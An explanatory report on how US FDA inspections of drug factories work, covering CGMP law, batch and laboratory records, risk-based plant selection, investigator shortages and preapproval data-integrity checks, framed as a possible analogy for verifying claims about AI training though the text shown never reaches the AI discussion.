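# FDA inspections of drug factories: how they work, what they find, and what they suggest for checking claims about AI training

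## What an FDA factory inspection is and what the law allows

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines for sale and polices how companies make them. In a factory inspection, FDA investigators watch production, question the staff and read the records to judge whether the plant follows the rules for making drugs and works as the manufacturer has told the agency. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counted 13,711 registered drug establishments at the end of September 2025, 8,895 of them in the United States and 4,816 abroad. Of these, 4,384 made finished drugs such as tablets and capsules, and 1,951 made only active ingredients, the substances that give a medicine its effect. Most of the rest were other kinds of establishments, including medical gas producers and blood establishments.

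The FDA inspects drug factories because a finished drug is poor evidence of how the manufacturer made it. Anyone checking an AI developer's account of how it trained a model faces a related difficulty.

### Why testing the pill is not enough

Patients cannot tell by sight, smell or touch whether a tablet is safe or will work. Laboratory tests reveal more, but they usually destroy the tablet, so the manufacturer tests a few and sells the rest. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a company that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million.

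A clean result from such a sample guarantees little. Suppose one tablet in a thousand is defective, or 2,000 in the batch, and the bad tablets are scattered at random. The probability that 100 randomly chosen tablets include none of them is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 percent. If one tablet in a hundred is bad, the sample still comes up clean more than a third of the time. At the lower defect rate, the laboratory would have to destroy about 3,000 tablets to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one bad one.

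Real defects are often hard to catch by testing samples. If a tablet press drifts out of adjustment for ten minutes, it spoils only the tablets made in that time, and an analyst who samples other tablets won't find the defect. A chemist who measures the amount of active ingredient may also miss a contaminant that nobody thought to look for.

For this reason the law regulates how a drug is made as well as the drug itself. The rules are called current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), and those for finished drugs are in parts 210 and 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They cover, among other things, the quality of raw materials, the upkeep and calibration of equipment, staff training, the running of laboratories and the investigation of anything that goes wrong. They are a legal minimum, and because practice must be "current", equipment that was the best available ten or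 twenty years ago may no longer be good enough. FDA deliberately lets each manufacturer choose its own methods of meeting the rules, so an investigator has to judge whether a plant's controls are adequate for the drug it makes, rather than just work through a checklist.

The law makes CGMP enforceable through the concept of adulteration. Section 501 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, sets out when a drug counts as adulterated. Some grounds concern the drug itself, for example that it contains something filthy or decomposed, or that its strength differs from what the maker claims. In 1962 Congress added section 501(a)(2)(B), under which a drug is also adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not conform to CGMP. In 2012 Congress specified that CGMP includes managing the risks of raw materials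 and establishing their safety.

So the government does not have to show that any tablet is bad. FDA explains that it can ask a court to let federal officials seize the drugs, or to order the company to stop violating CGMP, without direct evidence of a defect. I think the case for this rule follows from the arithmetic above, since a regulator who had to wait for proof of a bad tablet would often wait until many patients had taken one. But the rule makes the word "adulterated" less clear, because a drug may be legally adulterated and still be sound. This kind of adulteration is a finding about the plant, and does not establish how much is wrong with any particular pill. FDA usually advises patients who take such a drug not to interrupt their treatment.

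### One batch, from ingredient to release

Much of what an investigator can learn about past production comes from records. The important ones are easiest to understand by following an imaginary batch through the plant. The batch has 2 million tablets, each of which should contain 10 milligrams of active ingredient.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 211 (cGMP)* requires every drug factory to have a "quality control unit". The factory must test each ingredient, and the unit must accept it, before anyone uses it. The unit has the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, partly made drugs and finished drugs. It can also review production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that the factory fully investigated any that did. If a company hires another firm to make its drug, the company's own quality unit must still approve or reject the result. The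 purpose is to keep the decision to release a batch away from the people responsible for getting it shipped.

Operators then weigh the ingredients, blend them and press the tablets. As they work, they fill in the batch record, a step-by-step account of how the plant made and tested that batch. A good one is detailed enough for someone who wasn't there to reconstruct the work. The record shows which drums the ingredients came from, how much the operators weighed out, which machines they ran, who did each step and who checked it, and how many tablets came out compared with the number expected.

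Next, a laboratory analyst dissolves some of the tablets and runs the solution through a chromatograph, an instrument that separates the substances in a mixture and draws a peak for each. The size of the peak gives the amount of the substance. Suppose the result is 99 percent of the labelled dose, within limits of 95 to 105 percent. That figure goes into the batch file. It is calculated from raw data, the original records of the measurement, which include the instrument's electronic file, the printout from the balance and the analyst's notes on how she diluted the sample. The laboratory's computer system should also keep an audit trail, an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted a record, and when.

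Inspectors want these other records because the batch record can hide a failed test. Suppose the first measurement came out at 93 percent, and this was out of specification, meaning outside the limits the drug must meet. The plant has to investigate such a result. If the analyst instead deletes the file, tests again until she gets 99, and writes down the 99, the batch record looks flawless. Only the audit trail still shows the deletion, and only if the log was running and the analyst could not turn it off.

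After a batch is made, the quality unit reviews its record and releases or rejects the batch. FDA can inspect that record. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements*, it can also inspect the company's investigations of failures and periodic reviews of production data, which the plant must keep for a set time. By policy, FDA does not ordinarily ask for internal audit reports, because it thinks companies will look harder for their own faults if they don't have to hand over the results.

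### The power to enter and the price of refusal

Section 704 of the Act lets FDA officers enter any factory that makes drugs for interstate commerce "at reasonable times" and inspect it within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner. At most plants that make medicines for people, they can inspect everything on the site that bears on whether the drugs are adulterated, including records, files, processes and controls. The law excludes financial data, pricing, sales data other than shipments, personnel data other than the qualifications of technical staff, and some research data. It does not exclude trade secrets, so an investigator may well see them, but other federal laws limit what the agency can disclose.

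The Act does not define "reasonable". FDA has long held that its authority extends to whatever is reasonably necessary to achieve the purpose of the inspection, and it repeats this position in *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024). The decisions it cites in support of such inspections include *United States v. Biswell* (1972), in which the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless search of a licensed gun dealer's storeroom. According to an archived edition of FDA's manual for its investigators, they need a warrant at ordinary business premises only if they are refused or expect to be.

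On arrival, the investigators show their credentials and give a written notice, Form 482, to the most responsible person on the site. FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2026) is strict about these formalities because a mistake may prevent the agency from using the evidence it gathers. Every member of a team signs the form, and anyone who joins later has to issue a new one. One notice covers the whole inspection, even if it lasts many days. The Act requires this notice on arrival but doesn't require FDA to announce visits to drug plants beforehand. FDA may also request records remotely, before a visit or instead of one.

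Refusing entry to FDA investigators, or access to records that FDA may inspect, has long been a prohibited act that carries penalties. In 2012 Congress added section 501(j), under which a drug is adulterated if the owner, operator or agent of the plant "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". Without this section, a manager with forged records might reasonably prefer the penalty for refusing to whatever the investigators would find, but under it the refusal alone puts his products in the same legal position as a serious finding would.

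FDA interprets "delay," "deny," "limit" and "refuse" broadly, though its interpretation is guidance and does not bind the courts. It treats any statement or action meant to mislead the investigator as denial, such as sending the staff home and claiming that the plant is not producing that day. A plant may be limiting an inspection if it hands over only some of the requested records, stops production so that nobody can watch it, or obstructs photography that the investigator needs. The same can apply if it deletes columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over, or locks the file so that FDA cannot sort or search it. A plant can also refuse an inspection passively, for example by not unlocking a door or not answering the telephone.

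A plant that delays an inspection may be excused if it has a reasonable explanation. For example, investigators may have to wait until they have put on sterile clothing or until someone has translated a document, and a plant that runs one production campaign a month may ask for an inspection date when it will be in production.

I think this rule is well designed, but FDA can punish someone for withholding a record only if it learns that the record exists. It can act at once against a manager who openly refuses, but it may never notice that a manager has quietly left a notebook out of the pile.

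FDA cannot make a foreign plant admit its investigators, and an American warrant has no force in another country. The manual does not even require Form 482 abroad, though investigators should still show their credentials. But drugs from a foreign plant that refuses inspection appear adulterated, and FDA may turn them away at the port under section 801(a)(3) of the Act. Open Gov by Base's *FDA Import Alert 66-79* reproduces the standing instruction for such cases, which allows FDA to detain shipments without physically examining them. This gives FDA leverage only over companies that want to sell to Americans.

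### Kinds of inspection and the offices behind them

FDA does several kinds of inspection. A surveillance inspection is a routine check that a plant already making marketed drugs complies with CGMP. A preapproval inspection checks that a plant named in a pending application for approval of a new or generic drug is ready to make the drug, and that the application is true. A for-cause inspection follows a complaint, a tip or another sign of trouble.

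The reason for the visit can change how it begins. If someone has complained that operators don't record their work as they do it, the manual suggests that investigators might go to the production floor right after handing over Form 482, before any introductory meeting or tour.

Two parts of the FDA share responsibility for drug inspections. The Office of Inspections and Investigations (OII), formerly the Office of Regulatory Affairs, manages the investigators who visit the plants. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) reviews drug applications and evaluates the investigators' findings. A 2017 agreement between the two sets out their duties for every category of drug inspection.

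FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026) describes how the offices divide the work on a pending application. An assessment office within CDER starts the evaluation of the plant and decides whether it needs a visit. The inspection team may consist of OII investigators, CDER staff or both. After the visit, a programme manager, usually from OII, has at most 20 business days to enter a recommendation. An assessor at CDER then makes the final recommendation to approve or withhold. The assessor may never have visited the plant, and relies on what the team saw, copied and wrote down.

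## Routine inspections: choosing plants and examining them

A plant that already sells medicines to Americans can expect a surveillance inspection eventually, but since 2012 no law has fixed the interval. Before then, FDA had to inspect every American drug factory once every two years and had no comparable duty towards foreign ones. Congress replaced this rule with a "risk-based schedule" for domestic and foreign plants, under which FDA must consider plants' known safety risks when deciding which to inspect first.

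### How FDA picks a plant

CDER has ranked plants with versions of a scoring tool called the Site Selection Model since fiscal 2005. According to FDA's *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2023), Congress largely adopted the model's criteria in the 2012 law.

The ranking starts from CDER's catalogue of sites that make finished human drugs, partly made drugs or active ingredients for sale. The catalogue leaves out makers of medical gases and the "outsourcing facilities" that compound drugs in bulk, because FDA schedules their inspections separately. It also omits makers of inactive ingredients and of drugs used only in clinical trials, which FDA inspects when it sees a need. The catalogue is therefore much shorter than the list of 13,711 registered establishments, which also includes blood establishments and makers of animal drugs. *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government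 Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives 4,743 as the number of plants subject to inspection in January 2024.

The model gives each plant a risk score. Part of the score depends on the drugs: whether they must be sterile, how patients take them, how close a harmful dose is to an effective one, and how many patients use them. The rest depends on the plant. CDER considers how long ago FDA last inspected it, what the investigators found, what trusted foreign regulators found, and whether there have been recalls or other signs of trouble. One such sign is a field alert report, in which a manufacturer tells FDA about a possible quality problem with its own product.

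Since 2022 the law has also required FDA to consider the compliance history of other plants in the same country or region. If FDA has seldom visited a plant, that history may be some of the best evidence available. The rule may seem unfair to a careful manufacturer in a country with a poor record, but it leads to an earlier inspection rather than a penalty.

FDA's description of the model lists these factors but not their weights, so an outsider cannot work out where a given plant ranks. Some factors are based on data and others on expert judgement. CDER and the inspections office, OII, review the model every year, and outside academics reviewed it when FDA last made major changes.

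A plant that has never had a routine inspection goes on the list whatever its score. Some plants come off the list because FDA already knows that something is wrong there. If a plant's last inspection ended in FDA's most serious verdict, official action indicated, enforcement staff decide when to go back, and FDA drops plants on import alert from its routine planning. A manufacturer can't get off the list just by claiming that it no longer makes drugs for the American market, since CDER has to confirm this first.

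The model ranks the plants, but how many of them FDA inspects depends on OII's staffing. In a year when OII is short of staff, FDA could follow the ranking perfectly and still not reach many plants it wanted to inspect.

### Six systems instead of the whole factory

Before a surveillance inspection, CDER staff prepare a dossier on the plant, covering its products, past inspections, recalls, drug shortages, customer complaints and the findings of foreign regulators. The investigators then follow a standing set of instructions, compliance programme 7356.002. In an early edition, FDA (2002) explained that it did not have the resources to audit every aspect of CGMP in every factory at every visit, so it divided the work of a factory into six systems and let investigators examine only some of them. FDA's *Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2017), a later edition, describes the systems and gives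 examples of failings that could justify regulatory action.

| System | What it covers | A failing that could justify action |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The quality unit's reviews and approvals, and its handling of complaints, failures and returned drugs | A pattern of leaving discrepancies or complaints unresolved |
| Facilities and equipment | Buildings, air handling, cleaning, maintenance and calibration | Contamination with filth or another drug, or a demonstrated route for it |
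| Materials | Ingredients, containers, water, storage and distribution | Release of materials that do not meet their specifications |
| Production | Weighing, blending, pressing and the checks during these steps | A pattern of incomplete or missing batch records |
| Packaging and labelling | Approval, storage and issue of labels, and the packaging lines | Weak controls that could lead to mislabelled drugs |
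| Laboratory | Tests, test methods and studies of how long a drug stays good | A pattern of failing to keep raw data |

FDA's examples often use the word "pattern". One missing signature is a lapse, but if a dozen batch records are missing signatures, the quality unit probably isn't reading the records.

FDA can examine a plant this way because many procedures are common to all its products. If a plant receives, stores and tests every ingredient under the same rules, an investigator who checks those rules for three products has also learned something about the others. FDA goes further and holds that an adequate system should be adequate for everything the plant makes. That assumption is reasonable for shared procedures but weaker for steps that only one product needs. FDA lets the lead investigator decide which of those steps to examine.

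FDA considers a plant out of control if any one of its six systems cannot adequately assure the quality of the drugs. Finding two sound systems is much weaker evidence about the plant than finding one bad system, because the other four may be worse.

### Full and abbreviated inspections

A full inspection covers at least four of the six systems, and an abbreviated one covers at least two. Both must include the quality system. FDA's 2017 instructions call for a full inspection when a plant is new to FDA, when it has gone in and out of compliance, or when it has made important changes, such as adding a product that could contaminate the others. At a new plant, investigators should cover every system that applies. Abbreviated inspections are generally for plants with a good record and little change since the last visit. A contract laboratory may have only two systems, and examining both then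 counts as a full inspection.

Investigators who find objectionable conditions during an abbreviated inspection can expand it to a full one if their division agrees. They can also reduce a full inspection to an abbreviated one with the division's agreement.

FDA managers should rotate the optional systems from one abbreviated inspection to the next so that investigators don't check the same things every time. If each visit covers only the compulsory system and one other, investigators still need five visits to see all six. In a webinar, FDA (2023) described somewhat broader inspections, each covering the quality system and two or more others, which would cut this to three visits. On the old two-year cycle, which FDA no longer follows, three visits would have spanned four years and five would have spanned eight.

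GAO reported that for fiscal 2024 FDA planned to use abbreviated visits at certain low-risk plants, so that it could do more surveillance inspections in total and work through a backlog left by the COVID-19 pandemic.

### From a complaint to a batch

The quality system is the most important system investigators inspect, but they do not always start with it. At some plants they review it thoroughly before entering the production area, while at others they review it alongside another system. They check whether the quality unit has reviewed and approved the plant's procedures, and they use the problems the unit has recorded to decide where else to look.

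They also have to choose products. FDA asks them to pick a selection that represents what the plant can do, and to consider difficult products first. These include low-dose drugs, drugs that release their ingredient slowly, drugs with a narrow margin of safety, and newly approved drugs. Low-dose tablets are harder to make evenly because a little active ingredient has to spread through a lot of filler, and poor blending would give some patients too much and others too little. FDA gives calamine lotion as an example of a product that matters less. In its instructions, FDA asks for an "adequate" number of products but doesn't say how many that is.

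Suppose a pharmacist has complained that some tablets from the previous section's batch of 2 million crumble. An investigator might begin with the complaint file, to see whether the plant recorded the complaint, investigated it promptly and corrected the cause. The plant must also review each product at least once a year, and that review should show whether other batches had the same problem.

If three of them did, the investigator can pull their batch records and compare the number of tablets produced with the number expected. She can check the results of weight tests done during pressing, and the tablet press log, which shows when operators cleaned and used the press. The plant's change records may show that it altered a process or a piece of equipment shortly before the trouble began, and she would then want to know if anyone had considered whether the process still worked. In the laboratory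 she can compare the summary of test results with the raw data and look for measurements that the analysts made but did not use.

By now she has followed a complaint from the quality system into the production, equipment and laboratory systems. FDA lets investigators follow an item into another system to document a finding without having to cover the rest of that system.

Besides having investigators review documents, FDA tells them to observe, whenever possible, whether staff follow the written procedures. Investigators may also collect tablets for FDA's own laboratories to test, though FDA can act on CGMP violations even if the tablets pass.

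A weakness of this method is that the plant itself wrote most of the records. If nobody logged the pharmacist's complaint, an investigator won't find it in the complaint file. The dossier helps because it includes complaints and product defects that FDA learned of by other routes, and the investigator can check whether the plant's files mention them.

In October 2022 FDA revised the programme again. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Introduces Focus on Quality Maturity Metrics in Preapproval and Surveillance Inspections* (2022), investigators should now also assess how mature a plant's quality management is, beyond what CGMP requires. This could help FDA identify plants that are likely to avoid problems. But investigators should base their formal observations on the law and the CGMP regulations, so a plant that meets only the minimum requirements has not broken a rule.

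### How many inspections FDA carries out

In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, FDA carried out 3,377 surveillance inspections and 355 for-cause inspections. These figures cover medical devices as well as drugs, and there were more than twice as many registered device establishments as drug ones, so they do not show how many drug plants FDA inspected. Of the 3,732 inspections, 2,740 were in the United States, 218 in China and 217 in India.

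FDA said it spent about $221 million of its general funding that year on CGMP inspections of drug and device makers, or roughly $52,000 for each domestic inspection and $78,000 for each foreign one. The true cost is higher because these figures leave out the fees that companies pay towards FDA's work.

GAO counted human drug inspections separately through fiscal 2023. FDA did 1,671 in fiscal 2019, the last full year before the pandemic. The number fell to 750 in 2020 and 365 in 2021, then rose to 763 in 2022 and 1,065 in 2023, still 36 percent below 2019. These totals include preapproval and for-cause inspections, so there were fewer routine ones.

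At 1,065 inspections a year, FDA would need about four and a half years to inspect all 4,743 plants once, even if it never visited any plant twice. The same calculation for 2019, when the catalogue had about 4,200 plants, gives two and a half years. Inspection rates differ widely between countries. In fiscal 2023 FDA made 212 inspections in India, where 592 plants were subject to inspection, and 90 in China, where 487 were.

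FDA also carried out more for-cause than surveillance inspections in fiscal 2021, because it put off most routine work during the pandemic. Surveillance inspections were again the most common type by 2022, but FDA expected for-cause inspections to remain above their old level, partly because it was receiving more of the information that prompts them. The number of plants that FDA had never inspected, or had not inspected for five years, grew during the pandemic, and GAO found that this backlog still affected which plants FDA chose in 2024. Working through the backlog leaves FDA less time for the plants that its model ranks as most dangerous.

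### Too few investigators

FDA officials attribute the low numbers to a shortage of investigators. GAO found 25 vacancies among drug investigators in November 2021 and 51 in June 2024. Of the 51, 37 were in the general pool of about 230 positions, whose investigators are based in the United States and do domestic inspections as well as most foreign ones. FDA's offices abroad had a larger share of their posts vacant, with four of seven investigator posts unfilled in India and seven of nine in China.

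Hiring did not solve the problem, because between October 2021 and June 2024 FDA hired 105 investigators into the general pool and lost 105. New investigators typically need two or three years of experience before they inspect foreign plants alone, and until then experienced colleagues have to spend time training them. By May 2024, about 63 percent of FDA's drug investigators had joined within the previous five years.

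Of those who left the general pool, 61 percent took other jobs inside FDA. Pay was one reason, and FDA has since raised the maximum salaries it can offer investigators. But at least 42 percent of those who went to other FDA centres moved for the same salary. Officials said travel was the biggest reason people left. One investigator left home on a Thursday and travelled for 41 hours to start an inspection in China on the Monday. An investigator on a three-week trip to three plants may have to finish the first report before getting home.

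GAO recommended that FDA draw up plans to deal with travel, workload and work-life balance, and the health department agreed. FDA had held back because less travel would immediately mean fewer inspections. GAO replied that staff departures were already reducing inspections. GAO seems right, but FDA would have to accept fewer inspections now to do more later, and that choice would be hard to defend if a serious drug failure happened in the meantime.

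The number of drug investigators seems to have changed little between mid-2024 and October 2025. GAO's figures imply that FDA had about 215 in mid-2024. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, by FDA official Ivy Sweeney (2025), gives a preliminary total of 210 in October 2025 for the office that inspects human and animal drug makers. Fees from generic drug companies paid for 87 of them. The two counts may not cover exactly the same posts.

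In March 2026 Sweeney told a conference that the office had just over 200 staff and expected to add perhaps 45 over the next year or so. She also said that FDA's focus on risk-based inspections had kept it from making surveillance visits every two years (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA official*). She said plants could be less sure when investigators would arrive, but "at some point, we will come."

### Using other countries' inspections

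Under mutual recognition agreements, FDA can avoid some trips by accepting inspections from foreign authorities that it has judged capable of meeting American requirements. In fiscal 2025 it accepted 393, all but one of them routine. These inspections cover only drugs and biological products, and FDA counts them separately from its own.

The plants in question were all in the European Union or the United Kingdom. FDA also accepts some reports of inspections that European regulators make outside Europe, but GAO found that the number fell from about 30 in fiscal 2021 to fewer than five in 2023, because those regulators were travelling less. The agreements help with India and China mainly by freeing FDA's own investigators to go there, which leaves those investigators with longer and harder journeys.

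FDA can't always substitute a foreign report for a visit. The foreign inspectors may have looked at something else, or FDA may have a confidential tip that it wants to investigate itself. European regulators treat sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste as cosmetics, whereas FDA regulates them as drugs. Regulators without a mutual recognition agreement also share reports, but FDA has to judge each report separately. One such report was three pages long and had too little detail to be useful.

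### One-day assessments

In April 2026 FDA began testing a much shorter visit, the one-day assessment, and had completed about 46 by late that month (FDA 2026). The pilot covers food, biological products, medical products and clinical research, and FDA did not report how many of the 46 were at drug plants. FDA planned to continue the pilot through the end of fiscal 2026 in September.

Most of the visits ended with no action indicated, meaning that investigators found no significant problems. Some took more than a day because investigators did find such problems. FDA excludes higher-risk and more complex plants from these assessments, which it describes as an addition to ordinary inspections.

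In a day, an investigator can find out whether the plant does what its registration claims, whether the building is clean, and whether the staff can promptly produce the records she asks for. FDA intends to use such findings, including any mismatch between registered and actual operations, in its models for choosing plants. A one-day inspection is much better than none for a small, low-risk plant that might otherwise wait years for a visit.

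It is much harder to follow a problem through the records in that time. Drug inspections can take weeks and involve thousands of pages of records as well as computer files, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026). Investigators have to trace a failure from one system to another and check the controls that protect the data. In the example of the crumbling tablets, an investigator with one day might read the complaint file and one batch record, but she would be unlikely to reach the laboratory's unused measurements.

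The early results are hard to interpret because FDA chose plants that it had reason to think were low-risk, and even in ordinary inspections it typically finds more than 90 percent of drug manufacturers compliant. One would expect a run of clean one-day visits whether the plants were all sound or some had problems that take longer than a day to find. FDA could learn more by taking a random sample of the plants that passed, fully inspecting them soon after the one-day visit, and counting how often the full inspection found something serious.

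## Inspections before a drug is approved

Until the end of the 1980s, FDA reviewers judged a drug from the figures in the company's application, and the agency largely trusted companies to report their manufacturing data truthfully. That changed with the generic drug scandal of the late 1980s, when several manufacturers turned out to have submitted false data. A generic company does not have to repeat the brand-name company's clinical trials, but it must show that its copy delivers about the same amount of active ingredient into the blood at about the same rate, usually by giving both products to volunteers. At least one company had faked this comparison by testing the brand-name drug in place of its own.

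David Kessler, who became FDA commissioner in 1990, concluded that FDA had to audit the data it acts on, and said that "the honor system is out the window". FDA responded to the scandal by introducing preapproval inspections. The inspections have not stopped all fraud, since staff at the generic manufacturer Able Laboratories were still falsifying test results in the early 2000s.

The law allows FDA to approve a drug only if the methods, facilities and controls used to make it are adequate to preserve its identity, strength, quality and purity. An application fails this requirement if the plant is inadequate or the application is untrue. FDA's instructions for checking the plant and the application are in compliance programme 7346.832, which was revised on 29 June 2026 and took effect in its new form on 10 August.

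### Deciding whether to visit

FDA does not visit every plant named in an application. When an application arrives, CDER assembles a team of specialists in the active ingredient, the finished product and the manufacturing process, along with a programme manager and the person who would lead any inspection. Within 60 calendar days of receiving the application, CDER's manufacturing assessors should either ask OII to visit the plant or enter a recommendation on it without a visit.

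The team compares what the plant would do for the new drug with what FDA has already seen it do. FDA keeps a profile of the kinds of manufacturing each plant has shown it can do acceptably. A clean record with ordinary tablets is weak evidence that a plant can fill sterile injections. The team also looks at recalls, complaints, earlier inspection reports and the manufacturing process. FDA considers a process well understood when the company can explain what makes the results vary and can control that variation at every scale.

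FDA can inspect a plant solely because it has doubts about the application. Investigators may check whether the data are reliable or whether the plant operates as the company described.

Suppose a company applies to sell a 10-milligram tablet, and FDA recently inspected its plant and found that it made similar tablets well. The team might accept the plant based on that record. The case for a visit would be much stronger if the company planned to blend the new tablets in a building FDA had never seen, or if its test results looked suspiciously regular.

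If OII thinks a visit requested by CDER is unnecessary, the two offices settle the matter together, and the programme manager has 10 business days from the request to record the reason. CDER can also request a visit after the 60 days if reviewers discover a problem later, but this may delay the inspection report, which should reach CDER a month before the manufacturing review is due to end.

The 2026 revision was meant to speed up these decisions. *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA added a flow diagram and a separate section on alternatives to a visit. In the diagram, reviewers first consider whether the plant's record is enough. If it is not, they consider whether they can get the missing information without travelling, and if they cannot, they ask for an inspection. FDA had already included the alternatives in the previous edition,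 from 2022.

Biological products, such as proteins made in living cells, have a stricter rule. FDA's *Prelicense and Preapproval Inspections of CDER-Regulated Biological Product Manufacturers* (2026) quotes a regulation that allows the agency to license such a product "only after inspection" of the plants listed in the application. FDA still uses a risk-based approach, and considers earlier inspections and alternative tools when deciding whether a new visit is necessary.

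### When FDA can do without a visit

One alternative is another regulator's inspection report, which FDA can obtain under its mutual recognition agreements or confidentiality agreements with other authorities. A foreign report is probably the best substitute, because an inspector has at least visited the plant. But a European inspector doing a routine inspection would have had no reason to compare the plant's records with an application to FDA, so the report is better evidence about the plant than about the application.

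FDA can also request any records that it could inspect on site, and since 2012 section 704(a)(4) of the Act has required drug manufacturers to send them. A third option is a remote interactive evaluation, in which FDA staff watch live video of the plant, talk to its employees and look at shared screens. Plants take part voluntarily.

FDA does not treat record requests or video evaluations as inspections, and they do not satisfy the law's requirement that FDA inspect drug plants on a risk-based schedule. Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026) notes the same limit in describing the agreement between CDER and OII, which the two offices updated effective 21 October 2026. But reports from mutual recognition partners can satisfy the requirement. FDA may therefore approve a drug after assessing a plant only through its records, and the plant may still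 be due for an inspection.

FDA had to rely heavily on these tools during the COVID-19 pandemic. Citeline's *FDA Avoided Half Of ANDA Pre-Approval Inspections During COVID* reported that the number of preapproval inspections needed for generic drugs had fallen by more than 50 percent over four fiscal quarters. But Citeline's *Forty-Eight US FDA Drug Application Decisions Delayed By Pandemic's Deferred Inspections* reported that 48 decisions on human drugs were still pending because FDA had difficulty inspecting or assessing the plants. FDA considered six of those cases "mission-critical".

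The 50 percent figure measures how many visits FDA avoided, not how many problems investigators would have found on those visits. Remote methods seem weakest against a dishonest plant, because the plant's own staff make the copies and point the camera. FDA can ask for a particular audit trail, but it can't search the plant for other records. One useful check is that investigators who visit later may collect the same documents again and compare them with the copies the plant sent.

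### The four objectives

If FDA decides to visit a plant, the inspection team reads the manufacturing part of the application and studies the plant's history. Reviewers send the team their concerns in writing. FDA sets four objectives for the visit, some of which the team must cover every time.

| Objective | What the team tries to establish | When the team covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness for commercial manufacturing | Whether the plant can reliably make the drug for sale | Every visit for problems during development and for the proposed process; depending on risk for sampling and testing, contamination controls and quality procedures |
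| Conformance to the application | Whether the plant makes and tests the drug as the company told FDA | Every visit |
| Data integrity audit | Whether the original data support the submitted results | Every visit, in more or less depth depending on what the team finds |
| Commitment to quality in development | Whether the company develops drugs scientifically and with management's support | The first preapproval inspection of the plant, then periodically and after major changes |

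Investigators assess readiness by starting with what went wrong while the company was developing the drug. They look at test results outside the limits, calibration failures on machines intended for commercial production, and failures of similar drugs the plant already sells. They want to know whether the company found the causes and fixed them. Development records may be less thorough than those for marketed drugs, but FDA expects the company to document all its development data, including data it did not submit.

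Moving to a larger scale is often the hardest part of readiness. A powder that mixes evenly in a small blender may not do so in a large one. Companies show that a process works through process validation, in which they design the process from laboratory and pilot studies, test it on commercial-scale equipment, and then monitor it for as long as they sell the drug. By the preapproval inspection, a company must have data from the design stage, but it does not need to have finished the commercial-scale tests. It may also change the process as it scales up, which FDA does not count as a violation in itself.

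FDA can therefore approve a drug before the company has shown that the full-scale process works consistently, though the company must show this before it sells the first batch. This is a sensible compromise, because requiring full-scale batches earlier would make companies spend heavily on drugs that FDA might reject for other reasons. But it means that investigators are partly forecasting when they assess readiness, whereas conformance and data integrity concern what has already happened.

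Commitment to quality has the least influence on an individual application. FDA uses what it learns mostly to follow trends and decide which plants to visit. As in routine inspections, investigators should not cite a weakness in this area on Form 483 unless it breaks a CGMP rule.

### Comparing the plant with the application

A company's case for a drug rests on a small number of batches. For a generic, the most important is the biobatch, which volunteers took in the comparison with the brand-name drug. The company also submits data on exhibit batches, which it makes to support the application, and on stability batches, which it stores and tests over time to set the expiry date. These results are only evidence about the tablets patients will buy if the plant makes those tablets in essentially the same way, so inspectors check conformance to find out whether it does.

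The team watches the production lines and compares the equipment and its scale with the company's description. It reads the original records of the biobatch and other important batches, checks that each was as large as the company reported, and compares how the plant made them with the proposed commercial process. If it sees significant differences, it contacts the manufacturing assessors at CDER.

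To check that a biobatch is authentic, FDA recommends looking at shipping records, equipment logs, inventories and test results. The mixer's log should show that it was used on the day the company says it made the batch. Warehouse records should show that the ingredient arrived from the named supplier before operators weighed it, and shipping records should show that tablets later went to the clinic. A warehouse clerk who signs for a drum is keeping track of stock and usually isn't thinking about the drug application. Someone who invented a batch later would have to make all these records agree with it.

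The plant should also have kept some of the tablets used in the study. If they differ in colour, shape or embossing from the ones the volunteers took, FDA treats this as a possible sign of a data integrity problem. FDA laboratories can test samples from the plant to authenticate both the generic and the brand-name product, which can reveal the kind of substitution that occurred in the 1980s. FDA used to call these "forensic" or "fingerprinting" samples. Investigators collect them only when CDER asks for them or when something at the plant gives them a reason.

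The team compares the laboratory's test methods with the ones the company filed and watches analysts run the tests. It doesn't have to cover every method, and FDA tells it to concentrate on those that are unique to the drug, are technically difficult, or measure a property that matters a great deal to patients.

Investigators then check that the active ingredient comes from the maker named in the application and that no record points to a different source. If the company wants to add a supplier, investigators audit the data showing that the new supplier's ingredient is comparable, including in its impurities. They may also examine how the plant controls hazardous impurities such as nitrosamines, some of which may cause cancer.

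A mismatch does not always lead to rejection, and finding one can improve the application. In one FDA example, a team finds that a supplier's limits for an ingredient are wider than those in the application, so reviewers assess the ingredient and the company updates its application. In another, the team discovers tests of how fast the drug dissolves that the company never submitted, and CDER uses the additional results to ask for a revised limit on dissolution.

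In the most serious cases, the plant does not make the drug at all. FDA tells investigators to consider whether the operations seem beyond the company's abilities and to look for signs that a "subcontracted shadow factory" is making the batches without FDA's knowledge.

### Factual and contextual integrity

For the data integrity audit, investigators compare the original data with the summaries in the application. They don't have to check every summary and may choose the most important data or pick some at random. FDA suggests checking results on stability, dissolution, impurities and the evenness of the dose from tablet to tablet. With random selection, a company cannot know in advance which of its tables investigators will examine closely.

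FDA says submitted data should have both factual and contextual integrity. Data have factual integrity if an original record corresponds directly to the figure the company submitted. They have contextual integrity if the surrounding records also support the figure.

FDA illustrates factual integrity with a chromatogram, the chart of peaks that a chromatograph produces. A value in the application has factual integrity if an investigator can calculate that exact value from the area of the peak. Suppose a reference solution containing exactly the labelled dose gives a peak with an area of 2,000,000 units, and the solution made from the tablets gives 1,980,000. Dividing the second area by the first gives 99 percent, so a reported value of 99 percent has factual integrity.

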